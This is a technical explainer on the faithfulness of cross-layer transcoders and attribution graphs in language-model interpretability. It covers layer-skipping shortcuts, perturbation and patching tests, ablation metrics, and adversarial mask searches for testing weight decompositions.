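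One proposed remedy is to measure the length of each of a feature's decoders separately and add them up, so that writing to $N$ layers incurs about the same penalty as $N$ features. The researchers considered this the most promising fix but had not tried it. Someone else who tried it in CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The tanh may be the reason, since in the example above the change raises the penalty on the feature with two decoders only from $\tanh(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.993$ to $\tanh(4) \approx 0.999$. Preventing features from writing more than, say, five layers ahead might work better, because it limits how many steps a feature can skip. It would also greatly reduce the compute needed to train CLTs.

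### Signs of the shortcut in language models

The mechanisms inside language models aren't known in advance, so the evidence from them is indirect. The work on the Boolean model also included training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of roughly 12 to 15 active at each. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features at every layer, while the CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many as its later layers.

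In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the researchers measured how much of the direct support for the predicted token came from features at each layer. They used several dozen prompts, including memorised texts, ordinary sentences and prompts of their own. The cumulative share grew steadily with depth when they used per-layer transcoders, but with a CLT nearly all the support came from features in the first two layers. Different teams had trained the two kinds of transcoder, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

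One would expect both results if early features skip intermediate steps, but also if the CLT works as intended. A CLT is meant to represent a persistent concept only once, so all of that concept's later contributions count towards the early layer where it first appears.

The Copenhagen example from Ameisen and colleagues probably contains both situations. The chain that the CLT folded into layer 1 was a path of length 7 in the per-layer transcoders' graph. Folding the chain loses little if the layers only amplify one concept. Folding also reduces the risk of a broken trace, because one missing feature in a chain hides everything before it. If the transcoders had a 90% chance of capturing each of seven links, they would capture the whole chain only 48% of the time ($0.9^7$). But the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features involves two different concepts, so leaving it out could remove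 a real step.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* suggests a way to tell amplification from a real intermediate step. If an earlier and a later layer write in largely unrelated directions, the earlier one has computed an intermediate result. If they write in the same direction, they may just be reinforcing one feature. Researchers can also break the connection between the two layers. The behaviour should survive if the layers only add to the same feature, and fail if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result.

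The team's most detailed case is the MIT licence, a short legal text that accompanies much free software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer transcoders had two relevant groups of late features. One promotes every form of "sell", and the other promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. On this account, the model uses general grammar, supplemented by some memorisation.

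The researchers also found a feature for "sell" in the CLT's graph, but none for present-tense verbs. The important features led back mainly to features in the first two layers, which respond to particular tokens or are active nearly all the time. Someone with only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the passage and was using little or no general grammar.

When the researchers tested the present-tense features on other text, the features were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 prompts containing lists of verbs and in none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. This is good evidence that Gemma represents the form of the verb separately from the memorised passage, and that the CLT missed it. The label is incomplete, however, since nine of the 20 lists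 did not activate the features.

One reader commented that the case might show only that this CLT had missed a middle-layer feature, which a larger CLT might have included. The researchers replied that the sparsity loss favours such omissions, though one example can't establish how often they happen. They acknowledge that the CLT could be right about the licence and the per-layer transcoders wrong. They also mention that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, and they can't yet explain why. This is puzzling under their theory, since a memorised passage should be the easiest thing to put in a lookup table.

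### A language model with readable neurons

Hand-built models compute simple functions, and it isn't obvious that transcoders would make the same errors on language. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model whose own neurons can serve as the answer key. It has five layers and learned from short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active may contribute at each position:

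$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x))$$

Every MLP output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Another language model described neurons from the texts that activated them, then used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would be active on new texts. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing.

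The researchers trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, both with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each true neuron vector $u_i$, they found the most similar learned vector $r_j$ and averaged the similarities:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

A score of 1 would mean that the method had recovered the direction of every neuron's output.

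| Measure | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Similarity to the neurons' output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Similarity with four active features instead of eight | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| Similarity with the limit applied across a batch of inputs | 0.701 | 0.411 |

Transcoders outperformed autoencoders in every comparison, although their task was harder, since only the autoencoder receives the output it has to produce. Korznikov and colleagues think the harder task helps, because a transcoder has to match the MLP's behaviour across many inputs, while an autoencoder can find convenient vectors that the model doesn't use. This supports building replacement models from transcoders.

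The same figures show that a transcoder can have low error and still be far from fully recovering the mechanism. The transcoder's error is only 1%, but its average similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Even random vectors would score about 0.24 in this test, since each neuron is paired with the best of 8,192 candidates in a space of 256 dimensions. If the transcoder had recovered some neurons exactly and matched the rest only by chance, an average of 0.709 would mean that it had recovered about 62% of them. The true distribution is probably less clear-cut. Rarely active neurons count as much as any others in the similarity score but hardly affect the reconstruction error, so a transcoder can miss many of them with little increase in error.

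The setup also favoured the transcoder in the main comparison. The transcoder had the same width and sparsity as the MLP, so it could in principle have copied the MLP exactly, an advantage nobody has with an ordinary language model. The study didn't include a CLT, so its results aren't evidence about whether CLTs skip layers.

In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues went in the opposite direction and trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. The copy's outputs were close to the original's, with an error of 7.8%, which they call a faithful approximation. But its neurons were very different. Each drew mainly on about 150 of the original's neurons, and one combined neurons related to body parts, verbs, the word "again" and expressions of time.

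### Would agreement on new inputs be enough?

A reader of the Boolean study thought an unfaithful circuit is a problem only insofar as it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. He suggested running the CLT on inputs other than +1 and −1 to see whether its answers differed from the original model's.

One of the researchers agreed the test would be interesting but thought faithfulness required more than passing it. Two models could learn to multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. As with the two sorting programs, no one could tell them apart by their outputs, whatever the input.

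The one-step formula for the Boolean function comes close to such a case. Let $u = |a-b|$ and $v = |c-d|$. The original computes

$$i = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(u-1) + \text{ReLU}(v-1) - 1\big)$$

If the inputs can be any numbers between −1 and 1, neither $u$ nor $v$ exceeds 2. When both are at least 1, the original's formula simplifies to $\text{ReLU}(u+v-3)$, and so does the one-step formula. When either is below 1, both formulas give zero. They therefore agree on every input in that range, not just on the 16 in the training set. The difference appears only further out. For $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original returns 1 and the one-step formula returns 0. (The trained CLT may behave differently, since its features don't follow this formula exactly.)

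Between −1 and 1, the lookup table predicts every answer correctly, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model works out the two XORs or has stored the answers. Researchers might similarly ask whether a language model calculates the answer to a sum or recalls it. They can also monitor or change an intermediate step, but only if their explanation includes it.

Testing on more inputs may not identify the right explanation, even for someone who cares only about predictions. One set of experiments used a tiny network trained to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of two neurons each and ten connections. There are at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to keep some connections and delete the rest, which is few enough to check every subcircuit. Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. Some used different sets of neurons, with neither set contained in the other.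 Others used the same neurons and the same number of connections but wired them differently, so choosing the simplest subcircuit didn't single out one explanation either.

The experimenters then tried noisy inputs and extreme ones, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). When the network had learned from noisy data, these tests still could not separate its two best subcircuits. When it had learned from almost noiseless data, one leading subcircuit followed the network better under noise and another did better on extreme inputs. Some subcircuits computed XOR more reliably than the full network at certain noise levels. New inputs can rule out explanations that fail on them, but several incompatible explanations may pass, so the experimenters turned to interventions inside the network.

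## Perturbing both models and comparing the effects

The two Boolean models match on every input and at every layer, but making the same change inside both would probably reveal that the CLT had learned a lookup table. On the earlier input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$, $d = 1$, $e$ and $h$ are both 1 and the original returns 1. If a researcher lowers $e$ to 0 before the second layer uses it, the original's answer drops to $\text{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$. The CLT's answer stays at 1 because it comes from first-layer features that depend only on the four inputs, unless the change activates a second-layer feature that is normally inactive.

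Perturbation tests can also find similar mechanisms in models that produce different words. Suppose the original gives "lit" a score of 5.0 and "found" 4.9 after the lighthouse prompt, while the replacement gives them 4.8 and 4.9, so the top tokens differ. If suppressing the features for lamps lowers "lit" by 2 points in both models, they probably use information about lamps in a similar way, and a small constant error explains the different word. If it lowers "lit" only in the replacement, the replacement uses those features in a way the original doesn't.

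### Changing a feature in the original model

The original model contains no CLT features, so researchers have to translate a change in a feature into a change in the original's activations. To switch off a feature, for example, Ameisen and colleagues subtract its contribution from the original's MLP outputs.

Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, subtracting its contribution at each layer can remove too much. Suppose a feature at layer 1 adds 5 units in some direction at layer 2 and another 5 at layer 3. In the original model, the 5 units at layer 3 may be the layer 3 MLP's response to the 5 units at layer 2. Removing the first contribution then removes the second as well, and subtracting another 5 at layer 3 leaves −5 instead of 0. This double counting can become large over many layers.

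Constrained patching avoids it as follows:

1. The researchers run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a range of layers, say 1 to 5, and adjust the recorded MLP outputs in that range for the changed feature.
3. They run the model with those adjusted outputs held fixed, and with the attention patterns also fixed.
4. From layer 6 onwards, the original's own MLPs respond to the change.

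A feature at layer 3 may still change, but it can't affect the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5, because those are fixed. The result therefore depends on the range. If a feature acts mainly through other features at layer 13 and beyond, including those layers in the range hides most of its effect. If the range covered the whole model, no MLP could respond to the change, so the experiment would test nothing.

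Iterative patching instead recomputes the CLT's features layer by layer within the range, so each layer can respond to changes in the previous one. This includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but the replacement model calculates them, so the result partly compares the replacement with itself. Errors can also build up with each conversion of activations into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking attribution graphs.

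### Predictions about particular prompts

Ameisen and colleagues first used these interventions to check individual explanations. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the attribution graph, features for each word activate features for saying its first letter, and these promote "DAG". The researchers reversed the sign of the activations in one group of features at a time, for example from 3 to −3. Reversing the "Digital" features weakened the features for saying "DA", and so did reversing the "Analytics" features, as expected from the graph.

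On the prompt about Michael Jordan, the graph has two parallel paths, one for Jordan and one for sport in general. Suppressing either path strongly affected the answer "basketball" but had less effect on the other path. If the sport features depended on the Jordan features in a single chain, suppressing the Jordan features should have strongly affected both the sport features and the answer.

The clearest example is an addition problem, $36 + 59 = 95$, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the graph, one path works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, as expected if the paths are separate. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading much into the wrong last digits. The 8 could suggest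 that the model used the 9 twice, since $9 + 9$ ends in 8, but suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that $6 + 6$ would suggest.

These are good tests because the graphs predicted which parts of the computation would change and which would not. But they cover only a few prompts, and the researchers judged most of the results by their general pattern.

### Ranking the effects of ablations

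Ameisen and colleagues then tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, using constrained patching over the feature's own layer and the next two, and measured how much later features changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores, which combine all paths from one feature to another.

The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and the observed effects was 0.72. This measure compares rankings, so 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. At 0.72, the graph's ranking accounts for about half of the variation in the observed ranking ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$). In the plots for three example prompts, few pairs had high influence and no effect, or low influence and a large effect.

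A rank correlation doesn't show whether the graph gets the size of an effect right. This one also ignores the sign, because the influence scores are always positive and the researchers therefore used the absolute value of each change. If the graph showed one feature activating another, but in the original model it suppressed the other just as strongly, the pair would still count as a success.

### Comparing the whole response

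A broader test makes the same change in both models and compares everything that follows. Ameisen and colleagues use the local replacement model for this, since its activations equal the original's until someone makes a change. They freeze the attention patterns in both models and perturb one token position at a time, in one of three ways:

- **Encoder direction:** they add the vector that a CLT feature responds to.
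- **Random direction:** they add a vector with no particular meaning.
- **Upstream feature:** they change a feature at an earlier layer and compare what follows.

They consider upstream features the most realistic of the three perturbations. A random vector may point in a direction the model hardly uses, and the replacement is most sensitive to encoder directions.

At each later layer, the researchers subtract the activations of the unperturbed run from those of the perturbed run. With $h^{\ell}$ as the original's activations and $\hat{h}^{\ell}$ as the replacement's, the two changes are

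$$\delta^{\ell} = h^{\ell}_{\text{perturbed}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \hat{\delta}^{\ell} = \hat{h}^{\ell}_{\text{perturbed}} - \hat{h}^{\ell}_{\text{clean}}$$

Without subtracting the clean activations, almost any two responses would look alike. Suppose both models have clean activations of (100, 0), and the perturbation moves one to (100, 1) and the other to (100, −1). The cosine similarity of the full activations is 0.9998, even though the models responded in opposite directions. Subtracting the clean activations leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1.

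Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two changes, while the normalised error also takes their lengths into account. In its usual form, the error is

$$E = \frac{\|\hat{\delta} - \delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity and $r$ is the length of the replacement's change divided by the length of the original's. A replacement that didn't change at all would have an error of 1.

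One layer after the perturbation, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. For the largest CLT, similarity at this distance was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. If the responses were equally long, the formula would give $1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$, so the difference in direction alone would produce about the reported error.

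Even 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the comparison covers the whole residual stream, both models carry the initial change forward, and some agreement is automatic. Suppose the original's next layer responds with a change three quarters as long as the initial one and at right angles to it. A replacement whose features didn't respond at all would then have a similarity of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2}} = 0.8$$

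and an error of 0.36. These proportions are invented, but researchers could measure the real baseline by repeating the test with the transcoder's activations held constant.

### Why the responses drift apart

The discrepancies grow over later layers. The directions diverge gradually, but Ameisen and colleagues describe the effect on magnitude as potentially catastrophic. For example, if similarity falls to 0.5 and the replacement's response becomes three times as long as the original's, the error is $1 + 9 - 3 = 7$, whereas predicting no change at all would give an error of 1.

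The researchers suspect that frozen normalisation partly explains why the magnitudes diverge so much more than the directions. If a perturbation doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model rescales it to compensate. The local replacement model keeps using the normalisation factors from before the perturbation, so its next layer receives an input twice as large as it should be.

*One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post about the method, describes a different source of error. It reversed one feature in an eight-layer toy CLT and compared the graph's predictions with what the toy did. The similarity between the two was 0.997 after one layer, 0.796 after two and 0.483 after six. Freezing the normalisation raised the last figure only to 0.517. The larger problem was that about 20 of the 96 features per layer had crossed their activation thresholds, which a graph of fixed linear connections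 can't represent.

This is a reason to distrust a graph's predictions about large changes, but it doesn't explain the results of Ameisen and colleagues. The toy experiment compared a graph with the CLT it came from, not a replacement model with the original. The local replacement model also allows features to switch on and off, so it doesn't make the error found in the toy experiment.

Larger CLTs did not respond more faithfully when the researchers changed upstream features. The largest were slightly worse at matching the direction of the original model's response, and errors in magnitude grew more severe with size. Token agreement improves with size, so choosing a CLT by that measure would favor the largest, even though it responds to changes no more faithfully than a smaller one and perhaps slightly less so.

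Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) also show a mismatch between token agreement and mechanistic faithfulness. They matched the original model's tokens less often than cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) did, but their cosine similarities after perturbations were broadly similar. PLTs had a lower normalised error one layer after the change, although errors in the largest PLTs then grew slightly faster. Ameisen and colleagues think the CLT's shorter paths may give it an advantage over longer distances. They scaled the perturbations to the same relative size at the next layer for this comparison, because normalised error depends on perturbation strength.

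### Effects that a graph gets almost for free

Some predictions come true even if the replacement has the wrong mechanism. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B. The graph's weight $w_{A \to B}$ gives A's contribution to B's input per unit of activation. If the researchers change A's activation by $\Delta a_A$ and hold the MLP outputs fixed up to B's layer, B's input changes by

$$\Delta h_B = \Delta a_A \cdot w_{A \to B}$$

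The graph can't be wrong about this change, because the same weights produced it. None of the original model's MLPs has responded yet, and a CLT with meaningless features would pass too. Ameisen and colleagues say that constrained patching guarantees such direct effects when the patching range ends at the target feature's layer, and nearly guarantees them otherwise.

The knock-on effects of a perturbation are the informative ones. If the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the word "lamp", suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically. Whether C and "lamp" also weaken depends on the original model's MLPs after the perturbed range of layers, so the result can contradict the graph.

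The correlation of 0.72 combines direct and knock-on effects. Agreement is almost guaranteed for pairs of features with strong direct connections, so a separate correlation for pairs connected only through other features would be more convincing. Another result gives some evidence of agreement on knock-on effects. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and measured the KL divergence in the original model's predictions, influence scores covering all paths predicted the size of the effect better than direct connections alone. A feature's activation was the weakest predictor.

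### Strong pushes and chosen layers

Setting a feature to zero often changes the original model's output very little, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to push features to negative multiples of their natural activation, or add new features at much higher activations than usual. In the acronym example, reversing the feature group for saying "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on "DAG", while multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear effect. The researchers attribute this partly to the group having only one feature, compared with six in the group for the first letter. The second-letter group's influence on the answer was also indirect.

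More generally, they suspect that their features play the expected roles but capture only part of the mechanism. Suppose the original model spreads a piece of information over six equally strong directions, and the CLT has a feature for only one of them. Setting that feature to zero removes only a sixth of the information, but setting it to −5 times its natural value cancels the other five contributions if all six directions affect the next step in the same way.

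Compensation in the original model can also make effects smaller. *GIM* (2025) deals with self-repair, in which other components make up for an ablated one, so removing it appears to matter less than it should. *GIM* also cites studies of attention heads that suppress signals from earlier layers. If an early component contributes 10 units and a later head responds by removing 6, ablating the component may also stop the suppression, in which case the output loses only 4 units. Ameisen and colleagues warn that initially inactive parts could also respond to an ablation and dampen its effect.

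A strong perturbation may change the output for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism. Setting a feature to five times its normal strength puts the model in states that ordinary text may never produce. Perturbing unrelated features just as strongly would show how often this alone changes the output.

The researchers also usually change a whole group of features and report results for the layer range with the largest effect. Both choices are reasonable, since related features often serve the same function and constrained patching at the wrong layer hides part of an effect. But trying many ranges makes it more likely that one will show a misleading effect by chance. If each of ten ranges had an independent 10% chance of producing a misleading effect, at least one would do so 65% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Choosing the range on one set of prompts and testing it on another would avoid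 this problem.

Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. They would like to predict the effect of any feature, at any layer, on any other feature. Their case studies mostly check whether a group of features pushes later groups and the output in the expected direction. This check can succeed even when predictions about single features and exact effect sizes fail, which may explain why the case studies look better than the layer-by-layer comparison.

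### Other ways of changing a model

Causal scrubbing was an early standard for testing explanations by intervention. A researcher replaces an activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If one path in the addition problem uses only the last digit of 36, then replacing its activations with those from a problem with 46 or 86 should still give an answer ending in 5. If it doesn't, the path carries something missing from the explanation. This method uses activations that the model produces naturally, instead of removing them or pushing features to five times their normal strength.

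Results can depend heavily on how researchers carry out an ablation. Suppose a component almost always outputs a value near 10 and later layers rely on it. Replacing that value with zero could ruin the model's output, while replacing it with its average would change almost nothing. The component would seem essential in the first test and irrelevant in the second. Both results are correct, because later layers depend on the constant value but not on the small variations around it.

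Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined this problem in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model and checking whether the circuit can still do its task. Miller and colleagues identified six ways these experiments often differ, and showed with three published circuits that the scores depend strongly on these details. Under a more precise method, two of the circuits were much less faithful than earlier work had reported. One identifies who receives something in a sentence, and the other completes code documentation.

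The same caution applies to transcoders, though Miller and colleagues did not test them. A replacement model's faithfulness score means little unless researchers also report the perturbation's size, the layers involved and what they held fixed. Different choices could reverse the ranking of two replacement models.

Shared benchmarks can at least make studies comparable. Mueller, Shao and colleagues (2025) created *MIB*, which covers four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding the components and connections behind a task. The other tests methods for finding specific causal variables, such as a value the model stores and uses later. *MIB* also distinguishes two meanings of a faithful circuit, which can be either the part of a model responsible for doing a task well or the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

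Separate scores measure how well a circuit performs and how closely it matches the full model. Suppose a faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and a circuit reaches 1.2 because it leaves out components that cause errors. The circuit performance ratio is based on the area under the faithfulness curve across circuit sizes, so the extra 0.2 raises the score. The circuit-model difference is the area between that curve and 1, so the same 0.2 counts as a departure from the model. Only the circuit-model difference is a suitable standard for a replacement model, because a copy that avoids the original's mistakes is misleading about how the original makes them.

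Even when researchers agree on how to measure faithfulness, a test may not distinguish between explanations. In the experiments on the tiny XOR network, the experimenters couldn't tell the two best subcircuits apart by their outputs. They then changed the values of individual neurons, either within their normal range or far outside it. They did this to neurons that a subcircuit shared with the full network and to neurons that it left out.

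| Neurons changed | Normal values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by the subcircuit and the full network | One subcircuit follows the network slightly better | Most subcircuits pass |
| Left out of the subcircuit | Little effect, so both pass | All subcircuits fail |

Extreme changes therefore did not distinguish between the competing subcircuits. The experimenters think most subcircuits passed the test on shared neurons because the network uses the tanh function, which levels off for large values. An input of 3 gives 0.995 and an input of 10 gives almost exactly 1, so very different internal changes can have nearly the same effect. In the other extreme test, neurons that supposedly didn't matter affected the output, which counted against every subcircuit equally. One subcircuit had a better average across the four tests, but the experimenters did not consider the gap large enough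 to settle the question.

Their best evidence came from moderate changes to shared neurons. This fits Ameisen and colleagues' view that perturbing upstream features is more realistic than perturbing random directions. It is also a reason not to treat a stronger intervention as a stricter test.

### When the replacement chooses a different token

Most of Anthropic's perturbation results come from the local replacement model, which is built to produce the same token as the original, so they don't directly concern a replacement that writes its own text. If the local model responds to a perturbation as the original does, that supports the explanation of the prompt it was built for. But the full replacement model has different activations and may process the same words differently.

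Researchers could extend the test to the full replacement by giving both models the same text, making the same change and subtracting each model's baseline. The subtraction would remove constant errors like the one in the "lit" and "found" example, but not all of their effects. If a feature becomes active at an input of 1, and its input is 1.1 in the original and 0.9 in the replacement, a small decrease can switch it off in the original but have no effect in the replacement, where it is already off. A fair test would therefore average over many prompts and several sizes of perturbation.

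Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows where such a test would help. The researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 small that reached 59% token accuracy. They studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", for which a sensible completion is a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 that suppress years before the first date and promote later ones.

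The CLT also had features that promoted larger numbers, but their details often differed. An important feature at layer 8 was most active before later years in texts full of dates, but its direct effect on the answer hardly depended on the first year. It promoted 62 even when the war had started in 1790. Other features worked only for a narrow range of dates, more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison.

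Goodfire calculated these direct effects from the CLT's own decoder weights, and suggested that examining each feature in isolation might explain the mismatch. To test this, researchers could suppress the layer 8 feature's contribution in both models after 1711 and after 1790, then let the later layers recompute. If those layers correct for the first year in the same way in both models, that would support the CLT's account of this step, even though many of its tokens differ from GPT-2's. If they correct for it only in GPT-2, the CLT is missing part of the comparison.

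Passing this test supports a particular part of the explanation, on the prompts and at the perturbation strengths tested. It doesn't show why the models chose different tokens, because an untested path may have determined the choice. It also doesn't cover attention if the attention patterns were frozen. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to add explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, but those explanations need separate tests.

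A failure is most informative when it occurs soon after a perturbation of natural size. If the local replacement model responds wrongly at the next layer, despite having the stored errors and the right starting point, its transcoder is a poor guide to that step. A failure ten layers later is harder to interpret, because frozen normalisation or many small discrepancies could produce it. If the local model passes and the full replacement model fails, accumulated errors are the more likely cause, and the explanation of that prompt may still be useful.

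All these tests also depend on which changes researchers think to try. Researchers tend to start with the features their explanation treats as important, but the subcircuits of the XOR network failed when someone changed the neurons outside them. Bushnaq and colleagues address this by using an optimiser to search for the most damaging ablations of supposedly unimportant parts.

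## Adversarial ablation and Jacobian comparison

An optimiser can search for damaging ablations only if researchers have first specified which parts should not matter. Bushnaq and colleagues do this with a method that estimates the importance of each piece of the weights. If the estimates are right, removing any combination of unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. Olah proposes a different test, which compares how a layer and its transcoder respond to very small changes in their input. Researchers can use either test to judge a finished replacement, or add it to the training loss.

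### Pieces that cancel each other

A simpler test would remove all the unimportant pieces at once and check that the output stays the same. Suppose piece A raises the score for "lamp" by 5 and piece B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a method could rate both as unimportant and still pass the test. But removing only A lowers the score by 5, and removing only B raises it by 5. Both pieces affect the computation on this text, so an explanation without them is incomplete. Under the stricter rule of Bushnaq and colleagues, both count as important.

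They also construct a decomposition that passes the simple test but explains nothing about the original. For every text in the training data, it has a made-up piece that reproduces the original's output on that text. Each piece counts as important on its own text and unimportant on all others, and one last piece makes the total equal the original weights. Removing the unimportant pieces then gives perfect output on every training text, even though the decomposition can be built without looking inside the original. The decomposition fails the stricter test because weights act on every input, so pieces made for other texts interfere with the output if some of them stay in place.

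Passing the stricter test would also allow researchers to combine explanations. Let $S_1$ be the pieces that explain the output on text $x_1$, and $S_2$ those that explain it on $x_2$. A model with both sets should give about the same output on each text as before:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2)$$

Without this property, a researcher could have separate good explanations of how the model closes brackets and how it chooses pronouns, and still not know what happens when both sets of pieces are present.

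### Random and adversarial masks

In the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the mask for each piece $c$ is

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

where $g_c$ is its importance and $r_c$ is any number from 0 to 1. The masked pieces add up to new weights $W'(m)$, and the loss compares the two models' predictions on a batch of $B$ texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_b \mid W)\,\|\,f(x_b \mid W'_b(m))\big)$$

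The small remainder that the pieces don't cover always has importance 0, so the test can remove it or put it back too.

Nobody can try every combination of masks for thousands of pieces, and drawing $r$ at random gives too favourable a picture. Suppose there are 100 cancelling pairs like A and B, but each piece shifts the score for "lamp" by only 0.1. With random masks, what is left of each pair is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the total shift is typically about 0.4. Keeping every piece that raises the score and removing every piece that lowers it shifts the score by 10.

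Random masks also almost never remove nearly all of the unimportant weight. With 10,000 unimportant pieces, the average of $r$ is almost always between 0.49 and 0.51, so about half of that weight stays in place. This probably explains why a control decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues trained without adversarial masks did much worse than the adversarially trained version, especially at small values of $r$, where little of the unimportant weight remains. They also found that after training on random masks alone, a search could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

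An optimiser searches for adversarial masks by calculating how the loss would change with each $r_c$, moving every value a little in the direction that raises the loss, and keeping the values between 0 and 1. During training, it takes three of these steps for each update of the decomposition and carries its values over to the next batch, which saves computation. For evaluation, it starts afresh on each batch and takes more steps, because the search used in training may have got stuck.

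Bushnaq and colleagues give random and adversarial masks equal weight in training, but deliberately leave out masks that keep only the important pieces. They say training on those masks would make almost perfect reconstruction trivial without necessarily capturing more of the original's computation. The cross-entropy losses of 2.94 to 3.02 measured with those masks are therefore more informative than a lower loss from a method trained on them.

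### Longer searches

The following table gives the average KL divergence from the original model after searches of different lengths, on 128 texts of 512 tokens.

| Steps in the adversarial search | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks gave 0.24 in a somewhat easier test that masked only some of the weight matrices at a time. The average of 0.83 nats over all positions after 20 steps is already a large change, since it took 0.51 nats to change which word was most likely in the earlier three-word example. Yet 20 steps is the search length at which the generated text still made some sense.

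A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would be at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$ nats from the original. Somewhere between 80 and 160 steps, the masked model becomes worse than this uniform model, because it gives almost no probability to the original's most likely tokens. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces therefore ruins the output. The decomposition fails by the strict definition, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is less robust than they would like.

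These figures also depend on how many pieces the method rates as important. If it rated every piece important, every mask would be 1 and the search could do no damage, but the decomposition would explain nothing. A lower divergence after 320 steps would be an improvement only if the number of important pieces stayed near the current average of 205 per position.

### How much robustness to require

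Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal because it would rule out good explanations. A model may contain more circuits than neurons, with only a few in use on any text. The unused ones still add a little noise. Suppose each of 1,000 unused circuits raises or lowers a token's score by 0.01 at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.3. If an optimiser removes only the 500 or so that lower the score, the rest raise it by about 5. Complete robustness would require researchers to call all 1,000 circuits important, although the model hardly uses them.

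On a single text, this noise looks just like the cancelling pieces A and B. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore ask whether the same masks cause damage on many texts. The noise has different signs on different texts, so masks tuned to one text would mostly do no harm on others. Their practical example is an edit that removes a model's knowledge of biology. The editor chooses pieces that matter for biology, without regard to the noise they add to unrelated texts. If such an edit spoils the output on many unrelated texts, the decomposition has a systematic fault.

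They admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform on the texts they care about. A few failures on rare inputs may then be acceptable.

This is a good argument against requiring no change at all, but it doesn't make the figures in the table acceptable. The search must use the same value of $r$ for a given piece in all 128 texts, so noise peculiar to one text can't easily explain an average of 40.2 nats. The search could still have fitted its thousands of values to those particular texts. Researchers could check this by applying the masks it found to new texts and seeing whether the damage persists. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves suspect that much higher robustness is possible.

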